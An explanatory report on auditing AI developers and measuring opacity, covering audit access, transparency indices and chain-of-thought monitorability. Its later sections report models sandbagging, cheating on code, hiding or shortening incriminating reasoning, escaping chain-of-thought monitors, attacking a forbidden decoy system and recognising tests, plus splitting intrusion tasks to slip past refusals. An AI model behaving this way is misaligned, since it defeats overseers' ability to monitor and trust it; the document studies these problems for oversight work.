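The date for AAL-2 has passed, and such audits do not appear to be routine. In May 2026, Apollo Research was still asking for activations and fine-tuning access as a minimum standard. NPR reported that in September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document that pledged, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. A developer could keep that pledge with an AAL-1 audit. The date for AAL-3 looks optimistic too. An engagement could begin in early 2027, but the auditor would need years of monitoring to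 meet that level.

### Right about the model, wrong about the company

An auditor can assess one part of a company accurately and still mislead people about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it.

A developer has many models at once, including unfinished checkpoints, special versions for large customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the flagship may give it a correct, favourable report and still miss another model that carries most of the risk.

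Configuration drift happens when the system changes after the audit. The developer might keep the same checkpoint but add a web browser, loosen a filter or send some users to a different model. Any of these could raise a 30% score on the intrusion test. Gomez and colleagues expect conclusions about models to go out of date faster than those about surrounding systems or governance, and they cite an estimate that major model releases come roughly every 110 days. An audit that takes four months could describe a model the developer has already replaced.

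Safe components can also make an unsafe system. A model might refuse to plan a network intrusion in a single conversation, but an agent could break the same job into 20 harmless-looking steps and give them to the model one at a time. Conversely, strong controls can keep risk low even when the model would be dangerous without them.

The fourth error is checking security at the wrong boundary. A company might protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly. Someone who stole the weights could then run the model without the filters the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

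Deeper access to one model does not solve any of these problems, because an auditor could study every weight in the flagship model and still know nothing about an internal version. The higher assurance levels therefore extend the audit to the whole company as well as giving auditors deeper access to the models. A wider audit may be harder to get right, however. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluations, told NPR that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation to the results.

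### Access is not evidence

An auditor may see everything and still lack a reliable way to tell whether a model is safe. This is the main objection to focusing on access, and it is summarized in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Brookings published the piece after leading AI companies had promised to let outside evaluators into their operations, and asked how to make sure the results would be useful.

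A developer can miss problems even with full access to its own models and records. Anthropic checks the environments in which it trains its models, but according to MINT, the company has said that it had not quantified how well those checks worked and that they did not catch all the problematic environments in time. An outside auditor with the same access and methods would presumably miss some of the same problems.

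Behavioural tests have a similar weakness. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about anything beyond the test settings. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends treating safety evaluations like any other scientific experiment, where a measurement supports some claims but not others.

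In the intrusion test, the developer measured how often a model completed 50 tasks, but the important claim is that the model would not give much help to someone attacking a real network. White-box access would help an auditor find out whether the model was holding back, but it would not show whether the tasks resembled real attacks. To check this, the auditor might compare scores on the tasks with performance on realistic networks, or ask experienced attackers what the tasks leave out.

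Auditors need both access and tested methods, because a weakness in either limits the result. Suppose an auditor can see traces of half of all serious flaws, and its methods catch 40% of the flaws whose traces it sees. It will find 20% of all serious flaws. Full access would raise that to 40%, while perfect methods with the original access would raise it to 50%. Improving the weaker of the two helps more, and which is weaker may well depend on the task. Good methods exist for checking a company's arithmetic, but methods for detecting deception by a model are still developing.

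Access and methods also depend on each other. Researchers can't test whether a technique for reading activations detects deception without access to activations. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own measures and criteria, so that better access doesn't just tie them more closely to the developer's tests. The objection is therefore a poor reason for a developer to give auditors less access, though it is a good reason to distrust an audit that describes only how much the auditor saw.

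### The case for limiting access

Developers have good reason to be cautious. Model weights are extremely valuable and easy to copy. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks from outside evaluation. Someone could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities from its answers, tamper with it, or learn how to bypass its safeguards. An evaluator could also expose confidential material by accident, lose control of its login details, or keep its access after the work ends.

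An auditor with several competing clients could unintentionally carry trade secrets from one to another. Privacy rules can also limit access to some training data, and export controls may restrict what foreign staff can see. These problems also arise outside AI, and Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers.

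RUSI proposes matching protections to the type of access. Hurel and colleagues use a matrix to compare six types of access, from sending queries to inspecting internals, training data and computing infrastructure, against the seven risks, then assign technical, procedural and contractual protections to the developer, the evaluator or both. Evaluators would get only the access they need, for only as long as they need it. They also recommend common access tiers, shared security standards and regular revision as threats change. The severity ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, so they are informed judgements rather than measurements of how often evaluators leak secrets. Google supported the project.

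Other proposals borrow from corporate takeovers, where buyers examine confidential records in closed "clean rooms". Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, and that a company could divide its most sensitive information between auditors. The developer would also have to stay out of the auditor's test environment, so that it could not learn or influence the tests. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site evaluation but considered it unfeasible at the time. By August 2026, according to MINT, three outside investigators had spent six days at OpenAI looking into a security incident, although their agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

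### Testing a model without seeing it

Cryptography may let an auditor test a model without revealing its test questions to the developer or seeing the model's weights. Ordinarily, either the auditor sends its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read and train on them, or the developer hands over its weights, which it almost never does. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that avoided this choice.

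The pilot used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner should be unable to read. The two sides first agreed on the code that would run there and who would receive the results. The hardware then signed a statement of which code was running, the encrypted weights and questions went in, and the model answered inside the enclave. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names the two evaluators, AVERI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute. Neither saw the weights, and Google did not see the questions or the answers. OpenMined, the non-profit that makes PySyft, had run a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in 2024, using only a public model and public data.

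The code can be a trade secret too. MINT describes a design in which each side may hide parts of its code, but those parts can call only approved functions that can't access the network. The evaluator can then accept code it can't read, because it knows the code can't send the questions out.

In practice, Google and its partners did not fully achieve this. Some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, which AVERI accepted. Google's services also signed and verified the statement about which code was running, so the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was the cheapest in its family and fitted on a single graphics processor. The exercise produced no safety score, although AVERI gave Google a confidential report.

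Enclaves can also have flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security review of an enclave system that Meta built to process private messages. The reviewers found 28 problems, eight of them severe enough that an attacker might have bypassed the privacy protections. Meta's system is different from Google's but uses the same general approach.

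The pilot also gave the auditor only black-box access, since the evaluators supplied questions and graded answers. This setup would help an AAL-1 auditor keep its intrusion tasks secret and get a more trustworthy score. An AAL-2 auditor would still need to read the developer's logs and talk to the staff who decided which runs to count. Legal agreements and code review may slow such arrangements more than the technology does. MINT reports that they made up most of the expense, and that the enclave was expected to add less than 5% to the computing cost.

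## How can the opacity of a developer's evaluation records be measured?

Since 2023, researchers have scored AI developers on what they publish. Scores for what developers show their auditors are still proposals, although they matter more to anyone deciding how far to trust an audit. The AI Assurance Levels describe the access an auditor should have, but two auditors with the same access agreement could see very different amounts of a developer's evaluation records.

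### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known measure of public opacity is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which covers companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. It was designed to track whether the industry and each company in it were becoming more open, starting from the first edition in 2023.

Each edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company's score is the number it meets. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), has 34 indicators for the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power. It has 30 for the model itself, including its tests and release, and 36 for how people use the model and how the company monitors that use. For example, a developer meets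 one indicator if it evaluated the model's risks before release and published the results when it released the model.

Seven companies wrote their own reports for this edition, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two scorers judged each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgements and settled the other 138 by discussion. The companies could then clarify or add to their disclosures, and the average score rose by almost 10 points during this stage. A score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into the exercise.

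The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

These changes are hard to interpret because the index also changed. Only nine of the 2025 indicators are the same as in 2024, and 55 are new. Some of the others became stricter. Under the old version, a company could get a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation". The index also covered ten companies in 2023 and 13 in 2025. Much of the rise in 2024 came from companies publishing new information in reports they wrote for the index.

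However, some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies have also become less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, reports on its results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 74% the year before.

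A company's total score is a poor measure of how open its evaluation records are, because only nine of the 100 indicators deal directly with evaluations. Disclosing how much water a training run used earns as many points as publishing the results of risk tests. Wan and colleagues give the following counts for eight of the nine.

| What the company disclosed | Companies (out of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
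| Outside parties contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its safeguard tests | 0 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Almost every company published some results, but hardly any published enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. The sub-scores are also more informative than the totals. Anthropic's total was 46, for example, but it met 80% of the indicators on safeguards and none of those on computing power.

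One alternative is to give some disclosures more weight. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) bases 25% of a developer's score on safety evaluation, 20% on critical risks and 15% on training data. This suits a reader who cares mainly about safety, but the weights reflect a judgement about what matters, and different weights could change how the same companies rank.

### Scoring the reports on individual tests

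Reporting standards give a more detailed measure of how well a developer describes each test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge. The criteria cover, for instance, which version of the model the developer tested, how many times it ran the test, how human experts performed, and what score would rule out a dangerous ability. A report can satisfy each criterion fully, partly or not at all.

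*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write the standard. Counting partly met criteria, the o3 report met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test but 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. All three companies failed the same seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully described how it tried to get the best performance out of the model, or said what evidence would show its conclusion to be wrong.

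Those reports date from spring 2025 and were among the most detailed of their time, so they are a poor guide to the average developer then or to any developer now. But they show how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, in a version where the models had to pick one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which a model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's scores would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of troubleshooting.

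The Gemini report compared the model's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

STREAM measures how well a company reports its tests. McCaslin and colleagues note that it does not measure how good the tests are. A company could get an excellent score by fully describing a poor test.

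Audit cards apply the same idea to the circumstances of an evaluation. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) say reports should justify their methods, state their assumptions and limitations, and cover six features: who carried out the evaluation, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. They took 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators from 2023 to 2025 and scored each item from 0 to 2.

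The average score was 0.86. Reports did best at stating their limitations (1.30) and at explaining what the evaluators tested (1.25). They did worst on access (0.35) and on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). Thirteen of the 20 reports gave no information about access, and 17 gave none about selection or payment. Without those facts, a reader can't tell a deep review by an independent body from a quick look by a paid contractor. The scores measure candour rather than quality, so a report that admitted to having no independent review and explained why could get full marks for that item.

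The largest study of this kind, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, covering ordinary benchmarks as well as safety tests. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of those settings and the developers supplied none. Developers may keep better internal records of their private safety tests, but outsiders can't tell from a public score.

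### Why these scores measure only public opacity

The scorecard in *Silent Updates* (2026) measures whether an outsider can tell which model a company is serving and match that model to the company's published safety tests. It uses only evidence from public documents and ordinary developer accounts. If there is no evidence of a practice, the company loses points for failing to disclose it, but the paper is explicit that this does not show whether the company follows the practice in private.

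A high public transparency score can make a developer look better than it should, because the developer can disclose a lot of information that nobody has checked. The Transparency Index gives a point for naming the outside parties that evaluate a model's risks, whether they spent three days with the model or three months. A low score can also mislead, since a developer that discloses little publicly may still be open with its auditor.

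Under STREAM, a developer that leaves out details because they are dangerous to publish can still meet the criterion by showing them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and printing that party's statement in its report. The score depends on whether the statement exists, not on how much the third party saw.

### Proposed measures of auditor opacity

An auditor could calculate how open the developer had been from the audit's own record of requests, replies, reruns and drafts. The five measures below are proposals and are not in established use.

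| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests granted | Requests the developer met in full | All requests the auditor made | Grant dozens of trivial requests and refuse the few that matter |
| Claims traceable to raw records | Safety claims the auditor followed back to transcripts, settings and dated decisions | All safety claims in the system card and risk report | Make fewer or vaguer claims, or split easy ones into several |
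| Tests that reproduce | Reruns that came within an agreed margin of the reported score | All tests in the auditor's random sample | Insist on a wide margin, or offer only tests that are easy to rerun |
| Delay in answering | Average wait for a complete answer, in working days | Length of the audit, in working days | Send quick partial answers and count them as complete |
| Conclusions affected by redaction | Conclusions that lose meaning or support after redaction | All conclusions in the full report | Negotiate the wording before the full report exists |

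A high rate of granted requests can hide the refusal of essential ones. If a developer grants 36 of an auditor's 40 requests, the rate is 90%, but the four refusals might cover the discarded runs from the intrusion test, the version of the model with few safeguards, the raw chain of thought and the drafts of the risk memo. The auditor could guard against this by listing what it needs before it negotiates, marking the essential items and reporting on them separately. Otherwise it may drop requests that it expects the developer to refuse, which would raise the developer's score and make the audit worse.

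A claim counts as traced only if the auditor can follow every step from the claim to the records behind it. For the 30% score on the intrusion test, the auditor would have to get from the sentence in the system card to the score sheet, then to the 500 transcripts and the dated decision about which runs to count. Reuel and colleagues do something similar with public results, tracing a headline score on a mathematics benchmark to the version, subset and scoring rule behind it. The auditor, not the developer, should draw up the list of claims, because a developer could leave out the awkward ones.

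Reruns need a margin of error because a model's results vary between attempts. If attempts are independent, two runs of the 500-attempt intrusion test should score within about 6 percentage points of each other at least 95% of the time, so a rerun score of 33% would count as a match but 40% would not. Sampling only some of the tests adds further uncertainty. If 18 out of 20 reproduce, the share for all of the developer's tests could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Even a faulty test can reproduce perfectly, since a missing tool will lower the score both times.

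Delay is meaningful only relative to the length of the audit. A three-day wait takes up 15% of a 20-day audit but 75% of a four-day one, and SecureBio had only four days with Astra.

The redaction measure differs from the others because the auditor has already seen whatever the developer removes. It shows how much of the auditor's knowledge fails to reach the public. Counting conclusions is better than counting redacted words, because removing a single number can change the meaning of a whole report. The auditor could publish the count, much as METR has attached statements about redactions to its reviews. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators should sometimes receive the full report while the public gets a redacted one. A regulator with both versions could check the count.

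All these ratios leave out records the auditor doesn't know about. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, so they mark one catch and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one team of auditors finds 60 test runs in the developer's computing logs, and another finds 50 by interviewing staff and reading emails. If 30 runs are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30, or 100. Together the teams have found 80 different runs, so about 20 are missing. However, the estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. If the developer has hidden some runs from both teams, the true number will be higher.

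An auditor with weak methods could miss flaws even when the developer does well on every measure and its records are open. The measures also don't cover how hard it is to interpret the model's reasoning. They are best used to check an auditor's excuse that it would have found a problem if it had seen the records.

### Two developers in opposite order

Suppose two invented developers, Larch and Rowan, each undergo a 20-day audit. Larch publishes a 300-page system card with 60 safety claims, and Rowan publishes two pages with ten. In the table, public opacity is the share of 100 possible disclosures that the company did not make. Auditor opacity is the simple average of four figures: the share of requests refused, the share of claims the auditor could not trace, the share of tests that did not reproduce, and the wait as a share of the audit's length.

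| | Larch | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosures made | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Public opacity | 30% | 80% |
| Requests granted | 12 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Claims traced to raw records | 15 of 60 | 9 of 10 |
| Sampled tests that reproduced | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average wait for an answer | 8 days | 1 day |
| Auditor opacity | 61% | 8% |
| Conclusions affected by redaction | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

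Larch would score far higher than Rowan on a transparency index, but a clean audit report on Rowan deserves much more trust than one on Larch. Rowan resembles the company in the earlier calculation that closed its records to the public and opened them to its auditor. The calculation didn't cover a case like Larch, which publishes a lot of detail that readers could easily mistake for evidence, although the auditor could trace only a quarter of its claims.

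Redaction tracks public opacity here, since Rowan withholds from the public much of what it showed its auditor. Including redaction in the average would change auditor opacity to 51% for Larch and 18% for Rowan, which would make Rowan look worse for redactions that did not hinder the audit.

The average can also hide a serious problem. If Rowan's two refusals covered the discarded runs and the decision memo, a score of 8% would greatly understate the opacity of its records. Auditors who publish a single figure should therefore also publish its components and list the requests the developer refused.

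### Disagreement between raters

Finance researchers have had to measure companies' opacity from the outside. Morgan (2002), in *Rating Banks*, used disagreement between credit rating agencies as the measure. If a company's finances are easy to understand, two competent agencies should usually give its bonds the same grade. He found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's disagreed more often about banks and insurers than about other kinds of company. For banks, he attributed the uncertainty to assets such as loans and trading positions, whose risks are hard for outsiders to see or easy for the bank to change.

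Counting disagreements between reported scores is attractive for AI because it does not require the developer's cooperation, but there are currently few disagreements to count. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

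Much of the disagreement between AI evaluators may have more ordinary causes than opacity. Rating agencies grade the same bond on scales that are easy to compare, whereas AI evaluators often use different prompts, tools and versions of a model. For example, the two virology scores for o3, 59% and 44%, came from different versions of the test.

Agreement between scorers can rise while companies reveal less, as happened in the Transparency Index. Its scorers agreed on 85.2% of their judgements in 2023, 85.3% in 2024 and 89.4% in 2025, when the average score fell by 17 points. If disagreement tracked opacity, they should have disagreed more in 2025. The clearer indicators may have raised agreement, and two people can easily agree that a company has disclosed nothing. The comparison with Morgan's agencies is loose because these scorers were judging disclosure, not risk.

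Evaluators could also agree because they are missing the same evidence. Two auditors who relied on the developer's figure for the intrusion test would both report 30%, and neither would know that the developer had chosen which runs to count. If a third auditor found the discarded runs, disagreement would go up even though the records had become less opaque. Disagreement might therefore be lowest at the most secretive developers, where a measure of opacity should be highest.

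A fairer trial would give two auditors the same access to the same developer and ask each to decide independently whether the evidence supports each of 50 claims. The organisers would have to correct for agreement by chance. Suppose each auditor accepts 80% of the claims and they agree on 80% of them. If each had accepted 80% at random, they would still have agreed on about 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (80 − 68) / (100 − 68), or about 0.38.

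A figure for how often auditors disagree about one developer would mean little by itself, because the developer's claims might just be difficult to judge. Morgan drew conclusions from split ratings by comparing banks with other industries, and AI researchers would similarly need to compare several developers that made similar claims. Even then, disagreement would be more useful for identifying claims to examine than for scoring a company. If two auditors with the same records reach opposite conclusions about whether a model can break into networks, readers should want to know which records each relied on.

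### Unexplained gaps in reported results

Hutton, Marcus and Tehranian (2009), in *Opaque Financial Reports, R², and Crash Risk*, measured a company's opacity from its own accounts. Reported earnings include accruals, which are adjustments for things such as sales that customers haven't paid for yet. Researchers can predict a company's accruals from factors such as its sales growth and the size of its property and equipment. The part they can't explain may reflect managers' efforts to make earnings look better or smoother. Hutton and colleagues added up the size of these unexplained accruals over the previous three years, ignoring whether they were positive or negative, and treated a large total as a sign of opacity.

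A rough equivalent for AI would compare a developer's reported score on a dangerous-capability test with the score predicted from the model's general abilities. Suppose the predicted scores for three releases are 45%, 50% and 55%, and the developer reports 30%, 52% and 35%. The gaps are 15, 2 and 20 points, for a total of 37. An auditor might then ask why two of the three models did so much worse than expected on a test where higher scores would have triggered stronger safeguards.

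A gap between the reported and predicted scores could have an innocent explanation, since the developer might have removed dangerous material from the training data. The prediction would also be unreliable until researchers had comparable results from many models, and a developer that knew the formula could report scores close to the prediction. For safety, it would probably be better to keep track of whether each score is above or below the prediction, because a suspiciously low score is more worrying than a suspiciously high one.

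Hutton and colleagues also found that companies their measure rated as opaque were more likely to have a later crash in their share price, as one would expect if managers had been holding back bad news until they no longer could. The link seemed to fade after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American rules on company accounts, so a measure of opacity may stop working when the rules change.

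Researchers could test the proposed measures of opacity to auditors in the same way, by checking whether developers that refused more requests or had fewer traceable claims later corrected more of their system cards or reported more serious incidents. That would take several years of audits at several companies, and the auditors would have to use a common format to publish the refusals, waits and failed reruns they encountered.

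## How can the opacity of the model itself be measured?

An auditor could have every transcript from the invented intrusion test and still not know why the model failed 350 of its 500 runs. Some failures were refusals, and others happened because a tool was missing. In the rest, the model may have lacked the skill, or it may have had the skill and held back, which researchers call sandbagging. The transcripts could look much the same in both cases. They also don't show whether the model would act the same way on a real network if it didn't think it was being tested.

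Researchers look for the missing information in the model's written reasoning, in signs that it has recognised a test, and in the numbers it computes internally.

### Monitorability

*How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* describes the chain of thought as a lucky accident. Each generation of models had been harder to understand than the last, until developers found that models did better when they wrote out intermediate steps, which people could read. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another AI model, can detect what a model is doing from this text and other evidence.

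*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed the best-known way to measure a model's opacity, using three kinds of test. In an intervention test, researchers change the task, such as by adding a hint, and ask a monitor whether the change influenced the model's answer. In a process test, they set a problem with few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and ask the monitor which steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts something the researchers can check independently, such as whether the model cheated in its code. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 such evaluations in 24 environments.

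The researchers score the results with a metric called g-mean², which multiplies two rates. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. The metric is named g-mean² because it is the square of the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two rates' product.

Suppose a model completes 200 coding tasks and cheats on 40 of them. A monitor flags 30 of those 40 runs and 16 of the 160 honest ones. Its true positive rate is 75% and its true negative rate is 90%, so g-mean², the product of the two, is about 0.68. A monitor that never flagged anything would classify 80% of the runs correctly but score zero. One that flagged half the runs at random would score 0.25.

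Two monitors with the same score can perform very differently. A monitor that caught 90% of dishonest runs and cleared 75% of honest ones would also score 0.68, but it would miss four dishonest runs instead of ten and raise 40 false alarms instead of 16. The score also doesn't reflect how rare dishonest runs are. If the model cheated on only 100 of 100,000 tasks, the first monitor would catch 75 of those runs but also flag 9,990 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

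A low score may also reflect a weak monitor rather than an opaque model, so comparisons between models need to use the same monitor. Outsiders can now make some of these comparisons themselves, because *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the test data and the metric's code.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

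OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares monitors that saw only the model's chain of thought, only its actions, or both. Monitors that saw the chain of thought, with or without the actions, did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of reasoning, while monitors that saw only actions did better. Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. When OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length, the gap largely closed in three test environments but persisted in two others.

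Some of these comparisons rest on very little data. In a test of whether the models got the user's permission before acting, one apparent difference between them was mostly due to two runs that confused the monitor. In the same test, the monitor and the grader sometimes disagreed about which actions needed permission.

OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions in only 1.7% of cases and Sol in 16.1%, but Astra did so in 60.9%. A model that can shape its chain of thought on request might also do so for its own purposes, which makes the chain of thought weaker evidence. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not caused the increase by grading the chain of thought directly, but was still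 investigating.

Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, and when it does, auditors have no reasoning to read. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task it can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because the model broke fewer rules than Sol in alignment tests. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. However, OpenAI judged misbehaviour in this simulation by reading the chain of thought, so a model that wrote less incriminating reasoning could get fewer flags without behaving better. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Astra also did better in tests whose results depended on its actions. In one, Sol attacked a forbidden decoy system in 55.4% of runs and Astra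 never did.

The decline seems to have continued. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version of Astra was even better at escaping chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports, based on AISI's own pre-release tests, that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

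### Faithfulness and readability

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they change something that ought to be irrelevant and see whether the model mentions the change.

Suppose auditors ask a model 100 medical questions, then repeat them with the patient's opinion added. If 30 answers change and the model's reasoning mentions the opinion in 12 of those cases, the reasoning is faithful in 40% of them. But a model's answers also vary between attempts. If 10 answers would have changed anyway, the opinion caused only about 20 of the changes, and the auditors can't tell which ones. OpenAI therefore leaves out intervention results when fewer than 10% of cases show a detectable effect.

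In OpenAI's health test of this kind, the added information changed Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of that information. Astra's final answers still acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so an auditor who measured faithfulness only in the final answers would have recorded an improvement over Sol.

Faithfulness tests cover only the influences that researchers think to plant. A model might mention every planted hint and still leave out a motive that nobody tested for. Faithfulness can also differ from monitorability, since a monitor might correctly predict from the task alone that a model will cheat, even if the model's stated reasoning is made up.

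Reasoning can be faithful and still hard to read. In one coding test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code reorganisation, while Sol was more likely to call it a way around the rule. OpenAI considered Astra's wording more ambiguous, but not necessarily deliberately so.

Auditors could measure readability by giving people the reasoning from 50 runs, asking what the model did and why, and counting the correct answers. The choice of reader matters, because an AI monitor may be able to interpret shorthand that a human auditor can't. Monitorability scores could then stay high while human auditors became steadily more dependent on the monitor.

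### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure that might give early warning of further declines. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p) over a large body of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69.

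On OpenAI's main evaluation data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models have scored below 0.8. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability (a geometric average) that the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), the data come from OpenAI's internal codebase, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics.

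These numbers describe the base model, before developers train it to reason or follow instructions, so they can't show whether the finished model's reasoning is faithful or readable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. An auditor who relied on perplexity would have missed most of that progress.

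OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower base-model perplexity were better at reasoning without a chain of thought. It also found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI calls controllability and the ability to reason without a chain of thought imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

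Companies' scores are hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently and use different test data. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and dividing the text the same way. The model scored 0.819. Mowshowitz also reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve could result from how the company measured it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers who say that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

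Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and not to cross them until they have something like a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects current auditing methods to degrade further. Perplexity is better suited to setting such limits than to auditing a particular model, because developers can measure it before they train the finished product.

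### Evaluation awareness

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by how often a model writes in its chain of thought that it might be in a test. The rate depends heavily on the setting. The table combines results from OpenAI, Apollo Research's tests of Astra, and an OpenAI study of six models. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the six-model study.

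| Model | Setting | Runs that mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| Six OpenAI models | Test of whether they respect warnings | 57.0–83.7% |
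| The same six models | Comparable cases from real use | 4.6–23.5% |

Apollo had access to Astra for three days. It concluded that, given these rates and the short time, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

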